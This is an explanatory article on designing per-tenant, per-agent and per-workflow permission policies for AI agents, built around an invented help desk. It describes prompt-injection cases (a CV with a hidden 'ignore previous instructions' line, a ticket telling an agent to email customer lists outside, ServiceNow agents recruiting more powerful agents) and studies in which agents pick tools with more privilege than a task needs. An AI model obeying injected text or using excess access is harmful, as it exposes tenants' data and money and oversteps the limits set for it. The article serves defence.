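# Scoping AI agent permissions by tenant, agent, workflow and risk tier in multi-tenant products

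## Tenants, agents, tools and access policies

An AI agent's permissions determine what it may do in other software: which records it can read or change, what it can send out, and on whose behalf it can act. Scoping those permissions means limiting them to suit the customer, the agent, the task and the harm an error could do. The problem is most acute in multi-tenant products, where one company runs many agents for many customers at once.

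Multi-tenant software serves many customer organisations, called tenants, from the same running programs and, often, the same databases. Much subscription business software works this way because the vendor then maintains one copy of the product instead of hundreds. Tenants never see one another, but their data are stored together, and only the vendor's code keeps each tenant's data separate. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them.

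### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools and lets it call them in a loop, which is how Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a preprint, describe the arrangement. The surrounding program first shows the model a list of tools, with a name and a description for each. The model reads the user's request and writes out a structured call. For a customer who paid twice for the same order, the call might look like this:

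```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"ticket": "T-1042", "amount": 40}}
```

The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another call or a final answer. The model only proposes actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist in their preprint review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, that a model's decision to call a tool is not permission to call it, and that something outside the model has to grant that permission.

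The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which a server offers tools to an agent and receives its calls. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but the product's builders still have to decide who may do what.

### An invented help desk

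The following sections use an invented example with invented figures. A company sells a help-desk product to 200 tenants, each of which keeps 5,000 customer records in it. The product has 12 tools, 10 workflows and four agents that do the work. A workflow is a defined kind of task with a start, steps and an end, such as handling a refund request.

| Agent | Job | Tools it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sorts incoming tickets | read_ticket, set_priority, assign_ticket |
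| Billing | Handles charges and refunds | read_ticket, read_invoice, issue_refund, add_credit_note |
| Reporting | Compiles statistics | read_metrics, export_report |
| Account | Looks after customer accounts | read_ticket, search_customers, update_customer, send_email, close_account |

Two of the tenants set very different policies for these agents. A clinic forbids them to email outside addresses or issue refunds. A retailer allows outside email because it needs to reach its customers. It also lets agents issue refunds of up to $200 without approval until those refunds total $1,000 in a day. A person must approve any other refund.

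### Who is asking, and what they may do

Before the help desk can apply either tenant's rules, it has to know who is making a request. Authentication verifies the requester's identity, usually with a credential such as a password, key or token. Authorization determines whether the requester may do what it asks. A valid credential can prove that a call came from the billing agent, but it doesn't show that the agent may refund this customer, for this tenant, today. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for the entity that holds authorizations and is therefore accountable for their use. In an agent product, the principal behind a request may be a person, an agent or a service, and a single request can involve all three.

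They illustrated authorization with an airline. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. Boarding staff can also print the list of passengers on their flights. The airline might keep that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The permissions differ because the jobs differ, not because anyone is untrustworthy.

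Designers have several ways of writing such differences down, and Surapani and colleagues distinguish them as follows:

- Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as billing clerk, and gives the role to people or programs.
- Attribute-based access control decides from facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as the amount of a refund.
- Relationship-based access control decides from a link between requester and resource, such as ownership of a ticket or membership of a team.

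They expect agent products to need a mixture. A role is easy to administer but too coarse for a rule like the retailer's, which depends on an amount and a running total. Attributes can express that rule if the system gets them from a reliable source. If the agent itself supplies the reason for a refund, the check relies on information from the model it is supposed to govern.

Much of the thinking about good access policies goes back to the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. One of these is default deny, which they called fail-safe defaults and traced to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. It means that the system refuses every request unless a rule allows it. If somebody forgets to permit a legitimate action, a user complains and somebody fixes the rule. In a system that allows requests by default, a forgotten prohibition lets a dangerous action through, and ordinary use may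 never expose the gap. If the help desk's engineers added a thirteenth tool under default deny, no agent could use it until someone wrote a rule allowing it.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The agents in the table hold 14 of the 48 possible pairings of agent and tool, and under this principle the other 34 should not exist. Surapani and colleagues would also apply it to the arguments of a call (which customer, what amount) and to how much data the call returns to the model. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the case of a browser agent whose user tells it to comment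 on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. It needs access to that issue and its comment box, but to nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Checking only when an agent starts work is not enough, because the tenant may withdraw a permission while the agent is still making calls. Because permissions can change, Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is difficult when an agent works for several principals in the same hour.

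They offered all of this as warnings drawn from experience and said explicitly that these were not absolute rules. No experiment supported the warnings, but they have held up well, and both preprints start from them.

### The confused deputy

A program can pass every check and still do something that no one entitled to request it wanted. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which Hardy called a nearly true story. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers to many customers.

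Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the same directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

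A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. In one example, a customer had no right to write to a billing file, but the compiler had that right for a different purpose and used it on the customer's behalf.

Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write output files in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one was added. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability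 for a file of their own. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the attack could not begin.

The same accident could happen at the help desk. Its account agent acts on requests from a tenant's customers, who are allowed to see only their own records, but the agent's credential gives access to many more. A customer who asks about "my other account" and supplies somebody else's number is in the same position as the customer who named the billing file.

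### Prompt injection

Hardy's customer had to supply a file name where one was expected, but an attacker can misdirect a language model through any text it reads. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an agent will read it, to steer the agent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system.

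David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because security staff kept mistaking the problem for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can never be run as a command. A language model has no such division, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it.

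A model is prone to both failures because it receives everything in that single stream. A deputy avoids them by knowing whose authority covers each act, and Hardy's compiler failed because it had no way to express this. In a model's input, a tenant's rules and a stranger's ticket are the same kind of material, and nothing reliably marks whose authority is behind each line. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

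Agents cannot disregard every instruction they find in data, because they depend on some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation is outside text that has to change what an agent does. Similarly, an agent that learns from one ticket that the answer is in another should read the other. An attack differs in where the instruction came from and how far it shifts the task, and current systems establish neither well. Developers can train models to prioritize some instructions, mark untrusted passages or filter for known attacks, and Surapani and colleagues accept that training lowers the rate of unauthorized proposals. But none of these measures is a guarantee, and one that works 99 times in 100 still fails against an attacker who can keep trying. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and although this is a judgement rather than a proof,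 it is sensible to design systems on that assumption.

He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privilege than that party. This is a demanding rule for the help desk, where three of the four agents call read_ticket and any customer of a tenant can write a ticket. If the company followed it strictly, the billing agent would lose issue_refund whenever it read a complaint, even though it reads complaints to learn that a refund is due.

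### Compromised agents and confused agents

A compromised agent acts on an attacker's instructions. Suppose a ticket to the retailer contains hidden instructions to look up every customer in Ohio and email the list to an outside address, and the account agent follows them. That agent is compromised, and it is also a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the attacker has used its authority.

A confused agent misuses its authority by mistake, with no attacker involved. For example, if two customers share a name and one asks to close their account, the agent might close the other's. Despite the similar term, a confused deputy is different because it misuses its authority to carry out someone else's wishes.

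The two can look identical from the outside, because in each case the account agent sends a well-formed call with a valid credential to a tool it needs for its job. A filter that spots injected text would have helped with the Ohio list but not with the customer who lost an account. A limit on what the agent can do applies to both cases, and Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agent products and found violations of least privilege in cases involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the coding agents Devin and Cursor.

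An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or send with the authority it holds. If the account agent's credential gave it access to every tenant's data, the agent could read all one million customer records, rewrite them, email their contents to strangers and close the accounts.

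## Why one policy for the whole product fails

One list of allowed calls for all four agents and all 200 tenants would be the simplest policy to write, but it could not fit the help desk's work. A single policy like this gives the same result for the same call, whichever tenant, agent or workflow the call comes from. A long file with a separate clause for each tenant is really a set of tenant policies stored together.

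### Excess permissions

Let N(t, a, w) be the set of calls that agent a needs when it carries out workflow w for tenant t. If a single policy P is never to block legitimate work, it has to contain every one of these sets, and therefore their union U:

```
P ⊇ U = ⋃ N(t, a, w)     over every tenant t, agent a and workflow w

excess(t, a, w) = P − N(t, a, w)
```

Each agent can then make every call in P, including calls that only other agents need. At least one agent will have permissions it doesn't need unless all the sets N are identical and P contains nothing else.

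The help desk's four agents need 3, 4, 2 and 5 tools. The only tool they share is read_ticket, which three of them need, so together they need 12 different tools. The single policy has to allow every agent to use all 12.

| Agent | Tools needed | Excess tools | Some of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 3 | 9 | issue_refund, send_email, close_account |
| Billing | 4 | 8 | send_email, close_account |
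| Reporting | 2 | 10 | issue_refund, update_customer |
| Account | 5 | 7 | issue_refund, add_credit_note |

The triage agent can now refund money and close accounts. The policy allows all 34 pairings that least privilege rules out, which is 71% of the total. This share rises as the product grows, because every agent gets every new tool. If the product doubled to eight agents and 24 tools, and the agents needed 28 pairings, the policy would allow 192 pairings, and 85% would be excess.

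The company could choose a smaller P and accept some blocked work. For example, it might leave out close_account and have staff close accounts by hand. But the policy tends to grow, because people complain about missing permissions and rarely about ones they don't use. Each permission added after a complaint goes to all four agents at all 200 tenants.

Counting tools also understates the problem, because much of the danger is in a call's arguments. The billing agent needs issue_refund to return $40 to the customer on ticket T-1042, but the same tool could send $4,000 to someone else. In the preprint *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of excess permission on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. For each task, they generated calls that the task didn't need and checked whether a given rule would allow them. They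 weighted each call by its possible harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or a third party.

A rule that allows everything leaves 100% of this weighted excess open by definition. A separate list of allowed tool names for each task left 35.5% open and would have permitted 99 of the benchmark's 609 attacks. When the lists also fixed the tools' arguments, only 0.2% was left open and one attack would have been permitted. A product-wide list of tool names would have to combine the lists for all 97 tasks, so on these tests it would leave at least 35.5% open, and probably far more.

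The 0.2% is not a realistic target, because the researchers wrote that list from the benchmark's own solutions. Their labels are also open to dispute, because AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of them and the researchers decided the rest by their own rules. Still, the gap between 35.5% and 0.2% is so wide that a fair number of labelling errors would not close it.

Giving agents tools they don't need is risky partly because they often seem to use them, even with no attacker involved. The preprint *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough, and found that mainstream agents commonly chose a more powerful one. They did so more often after a tool had failed temporarily, and instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection then. Extra training reduced the problem substantially.

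*FORTIS* (2026) identifies two patterns in which models choose broader tools than they need. When a request covers several items, models pick a tool that works across many resources instead of using a narrower tool several times. When a narrow tool lacks an optional feature, they treat its absence as justification for using a broader tool that has it. At the help desk, a triage agent whose read_ticket call timed out might call search_customers to find out who had written in, and the single policy would allow that call.

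### Tenants with opposite rules

A company might accept the risk of a permission that a tenant doesn't need, but it can't choose to allow a call that the tenant forbids. Let F(t) be the calls that tenant t forbids. P must contain all of U, but to respect every tenant's rules it must also contain nothing from any F(t). If one tenant needs a call that another forbids, no single policy can meet both conditions.

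The clinic and the retailer need different rules for outside email. If the single policy allows it, the account agent can send patients' details out of the clinic against the clinic's instructions. If the policy forbids it, the retailer's agent can't reply to customers. Requiring a person to approve each message would slow the retailer down and still permit something the clinic has ruled out. A single refund limit causes the same problem. A $100 limit is too high for the clinic, which wants no refunds, and would stop the retailer's agents from issuing a $150 refund that the retailer is happy to let them handle.

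The more tenants a product has, the more likely their rules are to conflict. If each of the 200 tenants has an independent 1% chance of forbidding outside email, the chance that at least one forbids it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real tenants are not independent, since one clinic will probably want much the same rules as another, but a company with customers in several trades should expect some of them to disagree. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a preprint on multi-tenant agents, assumes such differences and gives each tenant its own tools and policies.

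Fixing the clash with an exception, such as "allow outside email unless the tenant is the clinic", would make the answer depend on the tenant, so the company would no longer have a single policy. The clinic's policy would also be in shared code, where the clinic could not read or change it.

AWS discourages a similar arrangement in its guidance for Verified Permissions, a service that stores access policies and checks requests against them. *One shared multi-tenant policy store* recommends against a shared store if tenants need unique policies, and *Amazon Verified Permissions policy stores* recommends one store per tenant for multi-tenant applications. This advice is about where to keep the rules. It doesn't quite settle whether the rules should differ, because a shared store can hold different rules for different tenants.

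### Faults that reach every tenant

When every tenant relies on the same rule, setting or secret, a fault in it affects them all. This can happen even if the tenants' data and software are separate, as a flaw found in ServiceNow's platform in October 2025 shows. Companies use ServiceNow to run IT support and other internal workflows, and each customer has its own copy of the platform, called an instance. A mistake in one customer's settings would ordinarily affect only that customer's instance.

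AppOmni, a company that sells security software for ServiceNow and similar platforms, found the flaw. Its account describes several weaknesses in the design:

- ServiceNow shipped its new connections for outside AI agents with the same secret on every instance, and the secret never changed.
- Those connections trusted anyone who had the secret. They matched a requester to a user account by email address alone, with no second proof of identity.
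- The AI application came with an example agent that had a tool for creating records in any table.
- An active agent could run for any user with the necessary permissions, even if the customer had never deployed it to a chat channel.

Together, these faults allowed someone without an account to impersonate an administrator and gain full control of an instance. AppOmni considered the shared secret and the weak identity check a fairly minor risk by themselves, since an impersonator could do little beyond sending misleading messages to support staff. The pre-installed agent, which could write to any table, made the flaw severe. Probably few customers needed an agent with that much access, but everyone who installed the application received one.

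MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and classes it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts a week later and disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026. The company replaced the secret and removed the agent. Customers who ran the platform themselves had to install an update.

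ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment added to the catalogue entry two days after publication. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out exploitation, because the platform treated an impersonator's actions as the real user's, which would make misuse hard to recognize later.

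If each instance had had its own secret, a stolen one could have been used against only one customer. The other shared parts, the weak identity check and the example agent's broad powers, would still have needed their own fixes. AppOmni also warned that customers could still build equally powerful agents themselves.

Default settings can have the same effect as a shared secret, because they act as a global policy for every customer who never changes them. CyberScoop describes earlier AppOmni research on ServiceNow's defaults, which grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. In tests, a user with few privileges planted instructions in a data field. An agent working for a more privileged user then read them and recruited more powerful agents to carry them out. The attacks worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intentional,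 and it clarified its documentation.

A separate ServiceNow fault in June 2026 showed that tenants can do little about faults in shared infrastructure. According to SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers, not hackers, accessed data*, a web address managed by ServiceNow accepted requests for customers' data without a login. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told the outlet that hosted customers could not fix the fault themselves. ServiceNow attributed the activity it had seen to security researchers or customers' own testing, but AppOmni's security chief would not call all of it benign before the investigation ended. The fault affected only some versions and configurations.

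### The case for a global policy

One advantage of a global policy is that somebody can read it from start to finish. An auditor who wants to know whether any agent may close accounts has only one document to check. The policy also covers new tenants from their first day. With 200 separate policies, an engineer who withdraws a dangerous tool has to change every policy that allows it and may miss some. AWS says the main benefit of a shared policy store is simpler management, particularly because nobody has to create another store when a tenant joins.

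Central control also makes repairs faster. In April 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber reported another critical ServiceNow flaw, which let outsiders run code on an instance. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow pre-auth RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts the next day, while customers who ran their own copies waited until July. The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) says those customers got the update in June. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by July, though ServiceNow told The Hacker News it had no evidence linking the activity to instances it hosted. The repair was a software update, but a vendor could tighten a shared policy just as quickly.

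The argument from auditing is weaker, because an auditor needs consistent records more than identical rules. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the company that makes the system, proposes recording the action, policy version, system state and decision for each call. With that record, an auditor could reconstruct why the retailer's agent sent an email and the clinic's could not. Checking many policies can also be fast. In Fatmi's own benchmark, with 256 policies on one workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, far less than a language model takes to produce a call. Writing and maintaining the policies is the larger burden.

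These advantages are a reason to keep a global policy as a limit that each tenant's policy can tighten but not loosen. An agent may then do only what every layer of policy allows. AWS describes a similar division on its security blog, in which developers need some policies that apply across all tenants, each tenant's administrators manage its resources, and its users control who can access their own.

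A ceiling resolves the conflict over email. It can permit outside email, and the clinic can forbid it in its own policy without affecting the retailer. A ceiling does much less to reduce excess permissions. If it has to leave room for every tenant's legitimate work, it must still contain U, so without narrower policies beneath it, the triage agent would keep its nine unnecessary tools. By itself, a ceiling can block only calls that no tenant needs, such as reading another tenant's records or issuing a million-dollar refund. Those calls are worth blocking, and the company can do it once for all tenants.

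A mistake in the ceiling still reaches all 200 tenants, but its effect depends on whether it loosens or tightens the ceiling. If an engineer accidentally removes the ceiling's limit on refunds, the clinic's ban and the retailer's $200 limit still apply, and only tenants that set no limit of their own are exposed. If the engineer accidentally forbids outside email, every tenant that uses it loses it at once, and none can restore it. AWS warns that mistakes in a shared store have wider effects, and for a ceiling the greater risk is outages, not breaches, provided the tenants' own policies are sound.

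That condition fails for a tenant that has never written a policy. If the system treats a missing policy as consent, the new tenant gets every permission under the ceiling. Default deny avoids this, but vendors dislike selling a product whose agents can do nothing until somebody writes a policy. The likely compromise is a starter policy. Many tenants will never edit it, so the vendor should review it as carefully as the ceiling and leave out refunds, outside email and account closures until a tenant asks for them.

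### When one policy is enough

A single policy is enough if every agent and workflow needs the same calls and no tenant forbids any of them. Suppose the company sold only a reporting agent whose one tool was read_metrics, and every tenant received the same weekly statistics. A single rule could then let the agent read the metrics of the tenant it is working for. This rule would leave no excess, because U would equal each N. Separate but identical policies would only give the company more copies to maintain.

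Even this product has to keep its tenants' data apart. AWS's *Amazon Verified Permissions multi-tenant design considerations* distinguishes this isolation from authorization. The reporting agent's rule is the same for everyone, but it works only if the system correctly identifies the tenant behind each request. If it misidentifies the tenant, even a read-only agent could show the retailer's figures to the clinic.

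Calling an agent "read-only" can also make it sound safer than it is. Sharma and colleagues gave excess calls their lowest weight when the calls were reversible reads. That is reasonable for a calendar, but a clinic can't undo the disclosure of a patient's record. A single policy suits a read-only agent when the data are both uniform and not sensitive.

Agents that differ only slightly may be able to share a policy. If only one of two agents needs to set a ticket's priority, for example, giving both the tool is probably less work than maintaining two policies. That may no longer be true if one of them also needs send_email or issue_refund, or when a tenant first requests an exception. The company should then write the exception as that tenant's own policy, because later requests will be much harder to handle if the first exception is written into shared code.

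## What a policy object contains

If policies differ by tenant, agent and workflow, they need a common format. A policy object is a stored, versioned record of which calls an agent may make, for whom and under what conditions. The enforcement point, a component outside the model that every tool call must pass, reads these objects and can block the call. This is the object for the retailer's refund workflow, in pseudocode:

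```
id:          retailer/refund-request
version:     7
owner:       the retailer's head of customer service
expires:     31 March 2027
applies to:  tenant = retailer, workflow = refund_request,
             any agent, any risk tier
effect:      allow
principal:   billing agent
action:      issue_refund
resource:    a paid order held by the retailer
conditions:  order.customer = ticket.customer
             recipient = card that paid for the order
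             0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
duties:      log the call, the decision and the policy version
             hide the card number from the model
             ask a person if amount > 200
                or unapproved_today + amount > 1000
limits:      unapproved_today adds up refunds by all agents
             refuse after 30 calls in an hour
```

A risk tier is a group of actions with similar possible harm. Under this policy object, the $40 refund on ticket T-1042 runs immediately. A $250 refund waits for a person's approval, and so does a $150 refund if the agents have already paid out $900 that day without approval. Other policy objects cover the agents' other tools.

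### Identifier, version and selector

A policy object includes an identifier and a version. Without them, a log might show that the policy allowed a $150 refund in March but not what the limit was at the time. The version also lets a tool reject permissions granted under an older policy, as in Fatmi's system, where each permission carries the policy version. In Fatmi's own tests on one machine, none of 50,000 attempts to use an outdated version succeeded.

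The selector, on the "applies to" lines, determines which requests the object covers. If the retailer's object had no selector, its refund terms would apply to all 200 tenants. A request that doesn't identify its tenant can also get the wrong policy. Cerbos, an access-control product, calls its selector a scope. According to Cerbos' *Scoped policies*, a request without a scope gets the base policy, which contains no tenant-specific changes. If a request from the clinic arrived without its scope, Cerbos would not apply the clinic's ban on refunds.

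### Principal, action and resource

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, has had a generally available policy feature since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. A sample rule in AWS's *Policy Overview* lets a user named refund-agent call a refund tool through a particular gateway if the amount is below $500. The gateway takes the user's identity from a login token, not from the model's output.

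A rule without a specific principal lets in anyone who can log in. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes a sample product for clinics and hospitals. Its rule for looking up a patient's history accepts any signed-in user. The login token includes a role, such as physician, but the rule doesn't check it, so a receptionist would pass as easily as a doctor. AWS notes that the role is there for future use. This is reasonable in a demonstration, but a real clinic would need to add a role check to the rule before using it.

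The resource in an AgentCore rule is the gateway, not the customer's order, so any limit on which orders can be refunded has to go in the rule's conditions or in the refund tool. Without that limit, the billing agent can refund any order the tool can reach.

Choosing the action is difficult because two tools may have the same effect. AWS's *Best practices for designing an authorization model* gives the example of a staff directory with two operations that reveal who belongs to a group. An administrator has to remember to restrict both, and a third operation added later would reveal the same information unless it was restricted too. AWS recommends a single permission to view group membership, which all three operations must check. Developers then have to document which permissions each operation needs.

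The help desk has this problem with add_credit_note. If another policy object allowed that tool without a limit, the billing agent could give a customer $400 of credit without triggering the retailer's $200 threshold. Making both tools check a shared permission to return money would prevent this.

### Conditions on arguments

Without its conditions, the retailer's object would allow a refund larger than the original payment, or one sent to a stranger's card. Conditions are also easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its sample rule tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but the opposite mistake would allow a payment that was meant to be blocked.

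The source of each value matters more than the arithmetic. In AWS's clinic sample, customers on the basic plan can look up patients only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The rule reads the hour from the tool call, where the agent is supposed to enter it after checking the time. A confused or compromised agent could enter 10 at midnight. According to AWS, AgentCore also supports time conditions that read the system's clock instead of relying on the agent.

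An amount that the agent supplies is safe to check, because the tool will pay out that same amount. An agent that enters $40 to pass the check can only refund $40. But the hour is a fact about the world, so a false value changes the decision without changing what the tool does. The same is true of the order's price and the ticket's customer in the retailer's object, so the enforcement point should get them from the company's database.

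According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore checks every policy against a schema, a formal description of the available tools and their arguments, which it generates from the gateway's tool list. This check can catch a misspelt argument name before the policy takes effect. Conditions can use only what the schema describes, so a comparison with the order's original price might have to go in the refund tool.

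### Duties and limits

A duty is something the system must do when it allows or refuses a call. Without the logging duty, nobody could later explain a refund. Hiding the card number keeps the model from receiving it with the invoice and possibly repeating it in an email. Products support different duties. An AgentCore policy returns only allow or deny, so human approval has to be arranged elsewhere, whereas Fatmi's system can also defer a call.

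Limits on rate and total are necessary because a condition on a single call doesn't account for earlier calls. Ten refunds of $150 would each pass the retailer's $200 test but total $1,500. The hourly limit also stops an agent stuck in a loop from overwhelming the retailer's staff with approval requests.

Enforcing these limits requires a record of earlier requests, but standard Cedar rules consider only the current one. In August 2026 AWS added a language called Dogwood that can express rate limits, time windows and required earlier steps, according to HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), a repost of an AWS article. AWS's documentation describes these rules as using a session's history. If the billing agent starts a new session for each ticket, a daily total would probably need a separate counter shared by all sessions. The clinic sample keeps its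 daily quotas, 50 requests for the basic plan and 500 for the premium plan, outside the policies. Because quotas like these count requests, they would treat a $5 refund and a $200 refund the same.

A shared counter must also handle simultaneous calls. Fatmi advises updating totals only after the system has permitted a call, based on the call's outcome. Suppose the retailer's agents have refunded $800 today, and two $150 refunds arrive at the same moment. Each check reads a total of $800 and allows the refund, so the day's total reaches $1,100 with no approval. To prevent this, the system could reserve the money during the check and release it if the refund fails.

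### Expiry and owner

Temporary permissions tend to become permanent. If the retailer raises its limit to $500 for the Christmas rush and sets no expiry date, the higher limit will probably still be in force in July. The owner can say whether a rule is still necessary. Without one, an engineer who finds an odd exception two years later has nobody to ask. The owner may not have the right to edit the object. AWS's sample refund rules contain neither an expiry date nor an owner, so a company that adopts their format would have to record both elsewhere.

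### The clinic's object

The clinic's object uses the same fields:

```
id:          clinic/no-refunds-no-outside-email
version:     2
owner:       the clinic's practice manager
expires:     never (review by 31 January 2027)
applies to:  tenant = clinic, any workflow,
             any agent, any risk tier
effect:      forbid
principal:   anyone acting for the clinic
action:      issue_refund, send_email
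resource:    any order or message held by the clinic
conditions:  for issue_refund: none
             for send_email: recipient is outside clinic.example
duties:      log the refused call
             pass the ticket to the clinic's staff
limits:      none
```

The main difference is the effect. The retailer's object grants a permission, while the clinic's removes one, even if another object allows the call. The clinic's object also covers every workflow and every agent. If it covered only refund requests, an agent closing an account might still be able to refund the last payment.

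The retailer's object contains an allow rule, so when it expires, the retailer's agents stop issuing refunds and somebody notices. The clinic's object has a review date instead of an expiry date because it contains a forbid rule, and the ban would end silently if the object expired.

The clinic needs no amount, total or hourly limit, because no refund is acceptable. It does need a duty to pass the ticket on, since a patient who is owed money should still get an answer. Cedar supports only simple wildcard patterns, so the pattern in the email condition needs to include the @ sign. Without it, a pattern that accepts any address ending in "clinic.example" would also accept one at "notclinic.example".

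### Storing each layer separately

With 200 tenants, four agents and 10 workflows, the help desk has 8,000 possible combinations. The company could write a complete policy for each, but a change to the global ceiling would then mean editing 8,000 objects. If it stores each layer separately, it needs far fewer:

```
allowed(t, a, w) = G ∩ T(t) ∩ A(a) ∩ W(w)

objects = 1 global + 200 tenant + 4 agent + 10 workflow = 215
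```

G is the set of calls that the global policy allows, and T, A and W are the sets allowed for the tenant, agent and workflow. An agent may make only the calls that are in all four sets. A fifth agent would add one object, compared with 2,000 if every combination had its own. Each object has its own version and owner, so the clinic can change its email rule without editing the billing agent's permissions.

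The smaller number may also be necessary in practice. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives a maximum of 1,000 policies for each AgentCore policy engine, the component that stores and evaluates them. AWS also limits the combined size of all policies for one resource in an engine to 200 KB. If every tenant used the same gateway, 215 objects would have to average less than 1 KB each, only slightly more than the size of the retailer's object.

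The count of 215 assumes that the layers are independent, so a tenant's rules are the same for every agent and task. Suppose the clinic wanted to allow outside email only when the account agent sends appointment reminders. Its tenant object would have to allow outside email, which would also make it available at the clinic in every other workflow that permits it. The clinic would need an extra object for that specific combination of tenant, agent and workflow.

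The retailer's refund object, the 216th, is an exception of this kind because it names both a tenant and a workflow. The retailer could avoid it by moving its refund terms into its tenant object, provided the same terms suit every workflow that issues refunds. If all 200 tenants wanted separate refund terms, the total would be 415, which is still manageable. If they all wanted their own terms for each of the 10 workflows, the total would be 2,215. If those terms also varied by agent, the company would be back to 8,000 combinations.

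Writing the exceptions as clauses inside the tenant objects would keep the object count at 215 but would not reduce the number of rules to read and test.

### Where to keep the objects

The company can give each tenant its own policy store, put all tenants' policies in a shared store with a tenant field, or arrange policies in a hierarchy with the tenants' policies under the platform's.

| Design | What separates tenants' policies | To change a global rule | To remove a tenant | A likely mistake |
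|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store per tenant | The store's identifier | Update all 200 stores | Delete its store | Some stores miss an update |
| Shared store with a tenant field | A check on the tenant field | Update one rule | Find and delete its rules | Someone omits the check |
| Hierarchy | The scope in the request | Update the base policy | Delete its branch | A tenant's rule overrides the platform's |

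AWS's *SaaS access control using Amazon Verified Permissions with a per-tenant policy store* shows how separate stores work in a document-sharing product. The user's login token contains a tenant identifier, which the program uses to look up the tenant's store. The program does this lookup with a temporary credential that can read only that tenant's entry, then opens the store with a second credential that works only for that store, so one tenant can't edit another's policies.

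The weakness is that the company has to copy the global rules into every new store and then update every copy. AWS accepted this for its sample because the global rules seldom changed.

Having a separate policy store for each tenant doesn't by itself keep the tenants' data apart. A sample rule in AWS's *Per-tenant policy store* lets a user called Alice view every resource without checking which tenant it belongs to, so another control has to block her access to other tenants' records.

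A shared store can include that check. In AWS's sample, one rule lets administrators view all data, and another refuses any request in which the user and the record belong to different tenants. If an engineer deleted the second rule by mistake, an administrator at the retailer could view the clinic's records.

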